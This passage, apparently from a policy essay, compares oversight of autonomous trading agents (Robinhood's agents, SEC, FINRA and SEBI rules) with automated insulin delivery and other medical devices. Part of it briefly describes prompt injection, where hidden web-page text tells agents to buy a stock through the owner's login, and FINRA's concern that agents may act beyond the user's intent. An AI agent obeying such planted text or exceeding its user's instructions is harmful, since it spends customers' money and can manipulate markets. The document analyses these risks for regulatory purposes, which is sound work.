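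This approach resembles the majority's test in *Quoine*, which also covers what people learn after the program starts. It would apply to a developer who released a program after seeing it cancel 99.9% of its large orders just after they had moved the price. But it would not support a spoofing conviction under the present statute, because the Seventh Circuit requires a specific intent to cancel. It could also discourage testing, since a firm that never looks for manipulation creates less evidence against itself. To work, it would have to treat the failure to run obvious tests as reckless in itself.

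**Strict liability.** The tiger comparison can also support a stricter rule. In common law, the owner of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, even if the cage was locked. Applied to trading, this rule would remove the need to prove anyone's state of mind and give firms a strong reason not to use programs they cannot control. The law already does something similar for simple duties. For example, Knight broke the short-selling rules even though nobody intended the sales.

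Manipulation is harder to treat this way, because intent often distinguishes it from ordinary trading. If cancelling orders soon after placing them were enough to prove manipulation, most market makers would be guilty. A legislator could instead prohibit orders that are likely to mislead other traders. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation does roughly this, and its basic definition of manipulation does not mention intent. But this test works poorly for artificial stupidity, where each program trades less than it profitably could and no single order misleads anyone.

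The requirement of intent seems worth keeping in criminal cases, since prison is a harsh response to a result nobody wanted or foresaw. Supervision rules suit most other cases better, and recklessness could justify heavier penalties when a firm knew what its program was doing. Some harm would then have no culprit, as also happens in accidents that involve no software.

Officials have so far been clearer about who should be held responsible than about what state of mind to require. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. That prevents a company from blaming its agent, but it does not settle whether the company must have been careless to be liable. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts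 are debating whether to use the existing computer-crime statute, FTC regulations or new federal laws against AI companies. Hall wants Congress to act promptly and warns against repeating regulators' trial-and-error approach to cryptocurrency enforcement.

All these proposals assume that somebody is responsible for the program. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner, and proposes a credit system for AI. The objection is stronger for cryptocurrency than for shares, because an order for shares can reach a US exchange only through a registered firm. Even if nobody admits to owning the agent, that firm has a customer's name on the account, must check the order against its limits and can cut off access.

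## AI agents in retail brokerage accounts

On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to its platform to trade for them. The agents take instructions in plain English, so customers do not need to know how to program. Regulators can find someone to question when a trade goes wrong, but it is less clear who supervises the trading. Robinhood states that it does not supervise the agents, and securities law does not require ordinary customers to do so.

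### Connecting an agent

Robinhood (2026) announced at launch that customers can bring an agent from another company. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use external apps and services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, to connect Claude or ChatGPT, a customer adds a Robinhood link in that product's settings, logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate "Agentic" account. The customer must already have an ordinary individual account in good standing.

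A Robinhood customer's AI agent can trade only in a separate account, with the money the customer has put there, which limits how much it can lose. However, it can read, and so could reveal, the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. Robinhood warns that once the AI company has this data, that company's terms apply to the data.

The agent works by calling tools on Robinhood's servers. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a guide from June 2026, lists tools that return prices for up to 20 stocks, place an order, and cancel an order. Another tool simulates an order and returns any warnings. The agent receives these warnings before the customer does. This has one advantage over Citigroup's warning window, because an agent can read 711 messages in seconds. But the agent may misjudge the warnings or fail to mention them to the customer.

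Robinhood sends a notification to the customer's phone whenever the agent trades, and the app shows the agent's activity and its profit or loss in real time. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer can tell the agent to trade without asking for confirmation. By default, that customer is then the only person who might be monitoring the trades.

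### Customers, trades and tool calls

The agents could trade only shares at first. Robinhood soon added options, and in July The Information reported that the company planned to add crypto. By November, according to the comparison site Finder, agents could also trade crypto, but not futures or event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. They also could not place options orders that combine several contracts.

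Finder, citing Robinhood, reports that about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion. That is less than 1% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. Many of them are probably experimenting with small sums. The average is about $8,000 in trades per account, which a customer would reach by buying and selling $1,000 of stock four times. The $1.6 billion is also a "notional" figure, which for options can be much larger than the money at stake.

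In September, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood's own figure is for uses of its tools, including requests for a share price. If every use were a $10 trade, the trades would add up to $300 million a day and pass the $1.6 billion total in less than six days.

Other firms offer similar connections. Roberts mentions eToro and Coinbase, and Finder adds Webull, whose customers' agents can also trade futures and event contracts.

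### A misunderstood instruction

One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in one day. Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, gives the agent this instruction, and tells it to check the price once a minute and not to ask for approval. At 10:00 a.m. the stock is down 2% and stays there. The customer meant one purchase a day, but the agent buys $100 of stock at every check. By 10:49 it has made fifty purchases and spent the whole $5,000. If the stock then falls another 10%, the customer loses $500 instead of $10.

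The notifications would help a customer who checked their phone at 10:05, when the agent had spent $600. A customer in a meeting until 11:00 would find 50 notifications and no cash. If the agent had needed approval, its second request would probably have exposed the misunderstanding at no cost. Human approval suits this kind of trading much better than market making, because the orders come slowly and the customer knows what they meant by the instruction. It would work less well for a customer who had approved every request for months and stopped reading them.

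Robinhood's automatic checks might not stop the purchases, because each order is tiny and a filter for duplicates has to allow some repetition. In this example, only the balance of the separate account limits the purchases even if nobody is monitoring them.

That limit protects the customer's other money but does little to protect the market. If 20,000 customers used the same model and it misread the same instruction for all of them, their agents would buy $2 million of the stock a minute, though no single account would look alarming.

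### What Robinhood disclaims

In the disclosures under its launch announcement, Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer assumes all the risk of the agent's orders and is responsible for monitoring positions and making sure the agent works as intended, although Robinhood warns in the same disclosures that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

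Robinhood has a reasonable argument for this arrangement. It did not build the outside agents, cannot test every model with every set of instructions, and may not know what the customer has told the agent elsewhere. According to Roberts, the company compares an agent's suggestions and actions to those of the internet or a friend. The comparison works for suggestions, since a broker is not responsible for a tip that a customer gets from a friend. It is weaker for actions, because Robinhood built the connection through which the agent places orders and could add limits to it.

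Robinhood advertises that its support staff can review what a customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. If they can do this after a complaint, Robinhood presumably has records that its surveillance staff could search for signs of manipulation. Under FINRA's Rule 3110, a firm must consider such red flags in its supervision, whether a person or software chose the trades.

The disclaimer may well determine whether Robinhood must repay a customer whose agent loses money, but it cannot release Robinhood from its regulatory duties. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it or the rules of bodies such as FINRA. The customer's consent therefore does not change Robinhood's duty of supervision, though the extent of that duty is still in question.

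### The agent inside the app

The question became harder on September 29, when Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents. Customers no longer need an outside AI product. They name an agent in the Robinhood app, choose a model from a company such as OpenAI, and fund a separate account. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's customers would have access that week, but Robinhood announced the agents as "coming soon" to eligible customers in the US.

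By default, Robinhood requires the customer to approve each trade these agents make, but the customer can turn this requirement off at any time. This is a stronger safeguard than the one for outside agents. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing an approval setting for those in November. Many people never change a default, but Robinhood also plans Loops, a feature that would let an agent follow a standing instruction around the clock. A customer who wants to trade while asleep has an obvious reason to turn approvals off.

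In late October, Robinhood's page *Put institutional power to work* advertised the in-app agents at the top, but its disclosures still described the product as a way to connect a "third-party AI agent" and repeated that Robinhood does not supervise "these AI agents". A reader could not easily tell whether Robinhood meant this disclaimer to cover the in-app agents.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent before release, makes the tester responsible for the strategy and every resulting trade. It describes the agent as a "first-party experience" powered by another company's language model. Robinhood provides the app, the tools and the connection to the account, but attributes the agent's output to the model and disclaims responsibility for it. Customers may have received different terms.

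The employee terms allow automations that run as often as once a minute, like the agent in the $100 example. Under those terms, pausing an automation or disabling the agent does not cancel orders it has already sent. An employee who disabled the agent in an emergency might therefore still have to cancel an open order separately. A kill switch would both stop the agent and cancel its open orders.

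Testers also had to accept full responsibility for any manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. This term can allocate losses between Robinhood and a tester, but it doesn't establish the scienter that regulators usually need to prove fraud. A tester whose agent traded manipulatively by accident might therefore be responsible under the contract but not guilty of fraud.

When the agent trades alone, it may skip quotes and disclosures that the app would normally display. In another clause, the tester agrees not to bring a claim over this, even if the law requires Robinhood to display that information. Section 29(a) is a serious obstacle to the clause as far as the clause is meant to excuse Robinhood from securities rules.

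### Duties that stay with the broker

Robinhood's duties depend partly on whose AI agent is trading. FINRA's published documents on AI agents do not set out those duties for these products, so the table is a reading of existing rules for trades in shares and options.

| Duty | Customer's outside agent | Broker's in-app agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange | Applies | Applies |
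| Best execution | Applies | Applies |
| Records of orders | Applies | Applies, and may extend to the agent's messages |
| Regulation Best Interest | Probably not, unless the broker itself makes a recommendation | Plausibly applies when the agent suggests a trade |
| Supervision under Rule 3110 | Covers the broker's staff and its business of accepting agents' orders | Probably also covers how the broker sets up and runs the agent |

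The SEC's Market Access Rule requires the broker-dealer with access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders. Retail brokers often send orders to a market maker instead of to an exchange. If the market maker then trades on an exchange, it has to check its own orders. The market maker does not know the customer, so the retail broker has to run any checks suited to a particular customer.

Best execution requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to get customers the most favorable price under current market conditions. This duty applies whether or not the trade was a good idea. If an AI agent orders a bad stock and the broker fills the order at $10.05 when it could readily have bought the stock for $10.00, the customer can complain about the extra five cents a share, even though the agent's choice of stock was the larger mistake.

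Agents could put some pressure on this duty. Market makers pay Robinhood for customers' orders because they can usually trade against them profitably. The Information suggested that agents might react to news faster than people do, which would make their orders less profitable for market makers and reduce the payments. Orders from agents with predictable strategies might be worth more to market makers. Robinhood would then have a financial interest in how its customers' agents trade, but it would still have to handle every order with the same diligence.

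Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule from 2019, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a securities transaction or strategy. If a customer's own copy of Claude suggests a stock and places the order through Robinhood, Robinhood probably hasn't made a recommendation. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice.

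That position is much harder to defend for the in-app agent. Robinhood selects the models on offer, provides the tools and market data, and advertises the agent as ready to review the customer's portfolio. Whether a message is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including whether a customer would reasonably take it as a suggestion to trade and how closely it is tailored to that customer. An agent that reads a customer's holdings and says they should sell half of their bank shares seems to meet both tests, and the customer may not know or care which company trained the model.

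An agent that only carries out an instruction has not necessarily recommended anything. If a customer asks for 20% of the account in one stock and 80% in another, the agent only has to work out the orders. The same agent might therefore trigger Regulation Best Interest in one conversation and not in the next, and Robinhood would have to distinguish between the two kinds of conversation if it wanted to comply only where necessary.

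When the customer turns off approvals and asks the agent to look for opportunities overnight, the agent chooses the trades. If the law attributed those choices to Robinhood, the company would be exercising discretion over the account, which usually requires registration as an investment adviser and brings a fiduciary duty to the customer. Robinhood has a registered adviser that manages portfolios, but it offers agentic trading through its broker-dealer.

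Duties that bind broker-dealers may not cover an agent's crypto orders on Robinhood, because a separate company, Robinhood Crypto, handles them. The customer still sees these orders in the same app.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

In a letter dated June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins to clarify these duties. The letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) quotes language from Robinhood's disclaimer without naming the company. It contains 13 questions and requests written answers by July 31. The press release from Foster's office, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists an eighth signatory, Brittany Pettersen.

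The most important question is whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties. The duties the members list include supervision, best execution, recordkeeping, order handling and Regulation Best Interest. Under the existing rules, most of these duties seem to remain but cover only the broker's part in the trade. That would still leave nobody with a duty to check whether the agent's decisions make sense for the customer.

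The members see the AI companies as the most likely candidates to fill this gap. They complain that the companies have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems make or enable investment decisions. They ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether either must act in the customer's best interest. Registration would suit a company that sells a stock-picking agent, but it fits a general-purpose model less well, because the model has many uses unrelated to investing and its developer may not know that a customer has connected it to a brokerage account.

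The members also ask whether the SEC has studied the market-wide risk that agents trained on similar data will trade in the same direction, as in the example of the 20,000 customers. Another question concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A web page about a small company could contain hidden text telling agents to buy its shares. An agent that followed those instructions would trade through its owner's valid login, so the broker's security checks might not detect the attack.

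The members also urged the SEC to return to the issues in a rule it proposed in 2023 on "predictive data analytics". The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they used certain technologies to interact with investors. For example, a broker that earns money on each trade could not have let its app steer customers towards trading more than was good for them. Critics argued that the SEC had defined the technologies so broadly that a spreadsheet might count.

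The SEC, under Atkins, withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025. It said it did not intend to issue final rules on them and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act. The withdrawal suggests that Atkins's SEC preferred to leave brokers' use of AI to general rules, though it came almost a year before Robinhood's launch and did not address customers' agents.

The 2023 proposal would have filled only part of the gap. It dealt with technology that a firm uses on its customers, so it might well have covered Robinhood's in-app agent, but it would be very unlikely to cover an agent that a customer brings from elsewhere. It also addressed only conflicts of interest, so it would not have covered errors such as an agent misreading an instruction and buying 50 times.

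In September, Roberts said it was unclear who would be liable if agentic trading went wrong. Finder's November guide described the regulatory framework as "still being written".

### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

FINRA has published more than the SEC on AI agents, but very little of it is binding. FINRA's 2026 oversight report only lists points about agents that firms "may wish to consider", though firms must still follow Rule 3110 and FINRA's other existing rules when they use AI.

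The risks FINRA lists are relevant to retail trading. Agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or lack the specialist knowledge a task needs. Their reasoning can be hard to reconstruct. FINRA also warns that an agent with a badly designed goal could make decisions that harm investors. For instance, an agent rewarded for short-term profit might take large risks with a customer's savings.

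*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the kinds of agent that FINRA's staff had heard about from member firms. They included "trade execution agents", which devise strategies and carry out transactions with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert noted that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than normal supervision allows for. But he did not advise firms against using them to trade, and a disclaimer under the post states that it creates no new requirements.

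FINRA's next oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, was more cautious. It suggested that firms keep agents out of systems for trading, payments, and changing customers' accounts, as Almazora reports.

The suggestion is easiest to follow for agents that do office work, such as summarising documents, because they do not need to place orders. It would effectively ban trade execution agents, so a firm that wants to use one would have to depart from the suggestion and be ready to explain its controls to an examiner.

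FINRA addresses its reports to member firms, so the suggestion does not obviously apply to a customer's agent. A cautious broker would therefore keep its own carefully tested agent away from the order system while accepting orders from thousands of customers' agents it has never tested. The difference looks odd but makes some sense, because a customer's agent can trade only with what that customer has deposited, whereas a firm's agent with broad access could damage many accounts at once. Robinhood's in-app agent falls between the two, since the firm provides it but confines it to one customer's money.

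The December report also describes a notable increase in account takeovers. Criminals use stolen logins, including those of brokers' employees, to buy small-company shares or thinly traded options and push up the price. If they can mislead a customer's AI agent through prompt injection, they can use the customer's money without stealing a password. Brokers could reduce this risk by blocking agents' trades in thinly traded securities or requiring approval for them, but no FINRA rule specifically requires either.

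### Registered algorithms in India

India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), chose to regulate retail customers' trading programs directly. It issued the framework in a circular in February 2025. It later postponed the start and set April 1, 2026, as the date the framework would apply to all brokers that let retail customers trade by algorithm through an API, a connection that lets outside software send orders.

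Under the framework, the requirements depend on how fast the program trades, who supplies it and whether the customer can know its logic.

| Program | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Customer's own, up to 10 orders a second | No registration, but the orders carry a general tag that marks them as algorithmic |
| Customer's own, above 10 orders a second | Registration with the exchange through the broker |
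| Supplied by a company, with logic that users can see and replicate | Registration with the exchange through the broker |
| Supplied by a company, with undisclosed logic | The same, and the supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm |

The exchanges set the threshold at ten orders a second, applied separately to each exchange and market segment. SEBI calls programs with undisclosed logic "black box" algorithms, and a supplier that changes the logic of one must register it again with a new report. This requirement is stricter than FINRA's approach, which requires the main developers at a broker-dealer to register but does not register the programs.

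SEBI also gives brokers more responsibility than Robinhood accepts in its disclosures. It treats the broker as the principal and the algorithm's supplier as the broker's agent, meaning that the supplier legally acts on the broker's behalf. The broker must handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading and monitor its API for prohibited activity. A broker in India therefore could not simply tell customers that it does not monitor the programs connected to its systems.

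It is unclear how the framework would apply to a customer who connects a general-purpose AI agent. The agent in the $100 example sends one order a minute, which is 1/600 of the threshold rate. If SEBI regarded it as the customer's own program, nobody would have to register it. Speed is a sensible test of whether a program might overload an exchange or disrupt a market, but a poor test of whether it will waste its owner's money.

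If SEBI instead treated the AI company as the supplier, the agent would probably count as a black box, because the customer cannot know or replicate a language model's reasoning. The company would then need to register as a research analyst. It would also have to decide which model updates change the "logic" of the algorithm. A company that updates its models every few weeks might decide that Indian retail trading is not worth the effort. Customers would be safer from untested agents but would have fewer agents to choose from.

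In an emergency, an exchange can use the tags and a kill switch to stop all orders from one registered algorithm, even if thousands of customers at different brokers are running it. That would help with a widespread mistake, since no single customer or broker could see all of it. However, the slow programs that don't have to be registered share a general tag, so the exchange presumably could not use it to stop one faulty agent without stopping the others.

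## Automated insulin delivery and other medical devices that act alone

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Automated insulin delivery systems adjust the dose every few minutes, day and night. Nobody approves most of these doses, and the person who is supposed to monitor them is asleep for about a third of the day.

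A company cannot sell an automated insulin delivery system in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it, but securities regulators rarely review a trading program before a firm uses it. Medical devices therefore show how oversight works when a regulator approves the software itself and asks for evidence of what its users can do.

### A dose at 2 a.m.

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin, and software, called a controller, that calculates the dose. In December the FDA (2025) cleared a controller called DBLG2, a phone app from the French company Diabeloop for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. The summary published with the clearance describes how it works.

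Every five minutes, DBLG2 receives a glucose reading, predicts glucose levels up to five hours ahead and sends the pump a command. It mostly raises or lowers the basal rate, a slow background supply of insulin. If it predicts that glucose will rise above a threshold, it can also order a correction bolus, a small extra dose. By default, the target is 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and the thresholds for low and high glucose are 70 and 180 mg/dL.

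Suppose a patient took insulin for a late snack and is now asleep. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. In simplified form, the controller's calculation might look like this:

| Step at 2:00 a.m. | Glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 200 |
| Expected effect of one unit of insulin that is still active | −40 |
| Expected effect of food the patient is still digesting | +30 |
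| Predicted level | 190 |
| Target | 110 |
| Excess over the target | 80 |

The predicted level is above 180, so the controller can give a correction dose. Two units would remove the excess of 80, but a controller programmed conservatively might give one unit now and recalculate at 2:05.

The controller has to account for the insulin it has already given. Insulin works over several hours, so at 2:05 the sensor will still read about 200. A controller that ignored the two units from 2:00 would give two more, and by 2:30 it would have given 12 units too many, a potentially fatal overdose. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guidance document, suggests limits on the total dose that include any drug the body has not yet responded to. The SEC makes brokers count open orders for much the same reason.

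Limits also matter when the sensor is wrong. If it reads 80 too high, the patient's glucose is really 120 and heading for 110, which is on target. Two units would lower it to 30, low enough to cause unconsciousness. A cap of one unit would leave it at 70. But a tight cap also slows the response when glucose is high, so the designer faces the same choice as a broker setting a limit on order size.

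### What the patient still has to do

A controller can cut the basal rate to zero, but it cannot remove insulin already in the body, just as cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If DBLG2 predicts that glucose will fall too low even without more insulin, it recommends an amount of carbohydrate for the patient to eat. Below 55 mg/dL it sounds an alarm, and the system then depends on the patient to wake up and eat when the danger is greatest.

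For this reason, DBLG2 is not meant for anyone who cannot notice its alarms, for example because of severe uncorrected hearing loss. It is also not meant for people who are unwilling to follow the instructions or cannot stay in contact with a healthcare provider. Diabeloop warns that it has not tested the system in people who have trouble feeling the symptoms of low glucose. These people have a lot to gain from automatic dosing, but they depend more on the alarm. Any patient woken by too many unimportant alarms may start to ignore them, as with the warnings at Citigroup.

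If DBLG2 loses contact with the sensor or the pump, the pump goes back to a preprogrammed basal rate. The Omnipod 5 system, made by the US company Insulet, has a similar fallback. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed rate until readings resume, according to the medical software firm Innolitics.

This differs from a kill switch because a patient who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis within hours, whereas a trading firm that stops a program often only misses trades. The preset rate is a compromise that may be too high if glucose was already falling when the sensor failed, so the system also has to alert the patient. Twenty minutes would be far too long for a trading program, but insulin acts slowly enough that a person who is awake usually has time to respond.

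Before a meal, the patient enters the amount of carbohydrate, and DBLG2 recommends a dose that the patient must review and confirm. Engineers call this a "hybrid" closed loop because the software controls the dose between meals but relies on the patient at mealtimes. Involving the patient at mealtimes makes sense because meal doses are large and the patient knows what is on the plate, while the sensor registers a meal only after glucose has begun to rise. But a patient who types 600 grams instead of 60 might confirm the resulting dose as readily as the Citigroup trader did, so a limit on the dose is still necessary.

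### How the FDA reviews a controller

US law puts a new type of medical device in class III, the strictest category, unless the FDA decides otherwise. The maker of a class III device must get premarket approval by showing that the device is safe and effective. The FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system, this way in September 2016. The system adjusted the basal insulin rate automatically, but users had to request insulin for meals.

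In July 2019 another company, Tandem Diabetes Care, asked the FDA to put its controller, Control-IQ, in a lower class. The FDA agreed that December and created a category for controllers that work with other companies' sensors and pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the rules. Makers of later controllers can use a less burdensome process, known as 510(k), in which they show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

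The maker of a controller in this class must provide clinical data, show that therapy stays safe when a connection fails, have a training plan for users and healthcare providers, and conduct a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely. The controller must store its commands, any malfunctions, and each alarm along with the user's acknowledgement, so an investigator can check whether a patient responded. By contrast, the exchange found that TD Securities had no reasonable system for recording traders' overrides.

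The FDA's 2023 guidance covers a wider range of devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including ventilators and anesthesia machines. It discusses the user in the most detail.

| FDA decision or document | Legal effect | User's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 approval of the MiniMed 670G | Approves one system | The user requests insulin for meals |
| 2019 class for controllers | Binds every controller in the class | The maker must study whether users can operate the device safely, and plan their training |
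| 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices | Recommends but does not require | The maker should test whether users can step in when safety depends on it |

In the guidance, the FDA warns that users may trust the automation too much, lose track of what it is doing or forget how to manage without it. If the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and intervene, the maker should submit test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Green wanted the same kind of evidence from government agencies. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions, so that they do not first encounter one in an emergency.

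The guidance also describes how a device that works well can hide a patient's decline. If an infection pushes glucose up, for example, the controller gives more insulin and the readings stay normal, so no alarm sounds. The FDA recommends that devices display how much they have delivered and warn the user when they have been working at their maximum for longer than expected.

User tests of these devices can be small. The DBLG2 test had 34 participants in a simulated setting in Cincinnati. If one user in 50 would make a particular mistake, there is about a 50% chance that none of the 34 would make it. A simulation is also unlikely to show which users would sleep through an alarm at night.

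Substantial equivalence also has a weakness, because each device can inherit the limits of the evidence for the one before. Diabeloop compared DBLG2 with an app called Tidepool Loop, whose clinical support was an observational study of people using a do-it-yourself version, with no comparison group. That weak evidence probably did little harm here, since Diabeloop also submitted results from six clinical trials of its own software.

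The FDA also cleared a plan for future changes to DBLG2. Diabeloop can make the planned changes without a new submission, but it needs one for a major change outside the plan. The device the FDA reviewed included a module that adjusts each patient's settings based on past glucose levels and doses. FINRA, in contrast, has not said whether retraining a trading program counts as a significant modification.

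### Trials and failures

Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *An Insulin Pump That Doses Itself, Tested in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports on a 13-week randomised trial of 319 adults who took insulin for type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Two in three switched to an automated system, while the others continued their usual treatment, mostly daily injections. Everyone wore a glucose sensor.

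Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the past few months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3% in the automated group and ended at 7.7% in the other group. Because both groups had sensors, better information cannot explain the difference. The pump may explain some of it, since most participants had been injecting insulin before the trial.

The trial provides good evidence that automation improves average glucose levels, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. About 213 people used the system for 13 weeks, roughly 53 years of use in total. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 years of use would have had about a 5% chance of appearing in the trial. If 100,000 people used the system, the same fault would occur about 100 times a year. The FDA can require controller makers to collect data after a device goes on sale, partly to find such events.

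When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it acknowledged that wrong or delayed doses "can still occur", as MobiHealthNews reported. It also mentioned lost connections and cyberattacks. One of the larger failures since then began outside the dosing software. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries but no deaths. The fault at Knight was also in a supporting part of the system.

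### Meals that nobody announces

Most of the recent US clearances made automated dosing available to more people or in more convenient devices. In 2025 the FDA cleared Medtronic's MiniMed 780G for adults with type 2 diabetes and allowed its algorithm to work with an Abbott sensor, according to MedPath's *FDA Clears Medtronic's MiniMed 780G System for Abbott Sensor Integration*. The smaller MiniMed Flex, which patients control by smartphone, followed in March 2026. It is for people aged seven and over with type 1 diabetes and adults with type 2, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Smartphone-Controlled Insulin Pump for Children, Adults With Diabetes* (2026). In November, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a tubeless pump that patients can wear for up to seven days.

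Even with these changes, patients still have to act at mealtimes. The Omnipod 5 algorithm that the FDA (2025) cleared in December is still a hybrid system. The iLet, another cleared device, makes the task easier. According to the FDA, its users describe a meal as small, medium or large instead of counting carbohydrates.

In January, Diabeloop (2026) announced that DBLG2 was the first system cleared in both the US and Europe for which announcing meals was "no longer mandatory". In March, Diabeloop (2026) corrected the announcement to reflect the FDA-cleared use more precisely, saying that patients should announce their meals, as the labelling instructs, and that its data were not a recommendation to stop. The software had not changed between the two releases, but the clearance covered how people were supposed to use it as well as the code.

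The data are fairly encouraging. In a randomised trial of an earlier version, 49 adolescents spent 5.89 percentage points less time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, or about 85 minutes a day, when they announced no meals. Removing human approval therefore made the automated system worse, but the adolescents still spent almost 14 points more time in range than with their usual treatment, a gain of more than three hours a day. These are averages, and Diabeloop acknowledges that some people did noticeably worse.

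The company also analysed records of everyday use from 1,212 adults. Their time in range was only about three percentage points lower on days when they announced no meals. This is weaker evidence, because people chose which meals to announce and may have left small ones unannounced.

Europe has gone further. In January 2026, a mode called CamAPS Liberty received the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. Patients using it do not have to count carbohydrates or order doses for meals, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

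Other fully automatic systems are at an early stage. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, which included use without meal announcements. The same article reports that the twiist system had recently been cleared for type 2 diabetes. Insulet has run a feasibility study of a fully closed loop for type 2 diabetes, according to RTTNews' *Insulet Presents Positive Pivotal Trial Data For Omnipod 6 And FLC*. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that automated systems still rely on patients to announce meals and exercise. A group led by the diabetes charity Breakthrough T1D has defined what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop, whatever technology it uses.

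### SEDASYS and the anesthetist nearby

The FDA can also approve a device on the condition that a qualified person is nearby. SEDASYS, a device from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave the sedative propofol to healthy patients during routine colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, so an error can become an emergency within minutes.

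In May 2009, an advisory panel recommended approving the machine as long as a three-person team was present whenever it was in use, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The FDA's device center rejected it anyway, and the company appealed through a rarely used process. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) gives the approval date as May 3, 2013, almost four years after the panel's vote.

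According to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System*, the company could offer SEDASYS only to facilities where an anesthesia professional was immediately available. The person giving the sedation also needed training in how propofol affects the heart and breathing. The anesthesia professional did not have to approve each dose change, or even be in the room, but had to be able to rescue a patient if the machine and the team failed.

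The FDA also required studies of how users responded to alarms and when anesthesia professionals had to intervene. Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM* explains that the results were meant to help determine whether the rule about having those professionals nearby could be dropped. This is a sensible way to reduce human supervision, because the evidence comes from routine use and concerns the safeguard that might be removed.

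Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016 after poor sales. The staffing condition may have made the machine safer, but it probably also reduced sales, because a clinic that must keep an anesthesia professional available saves less by buying the machine.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to reduce human review in stages. Since January 2026, Doctronic has piloted an AI system there that assesses whether patients can renew their prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that waive certain rules for a company (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The FDA adds conditions before a product goes on sale, whereas Utah relaxed existing rules to observe the product in use.

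The pilot covers patients with chronic conditions who are stable on their drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests. The AI must refer a patient to a doctor if it finds worrying symptoms or a possible drug interaction. When the Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor.

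Physicians' involvement is supposed to decrease as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| One | Approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| Three | Reviews a random sample, about 10% |

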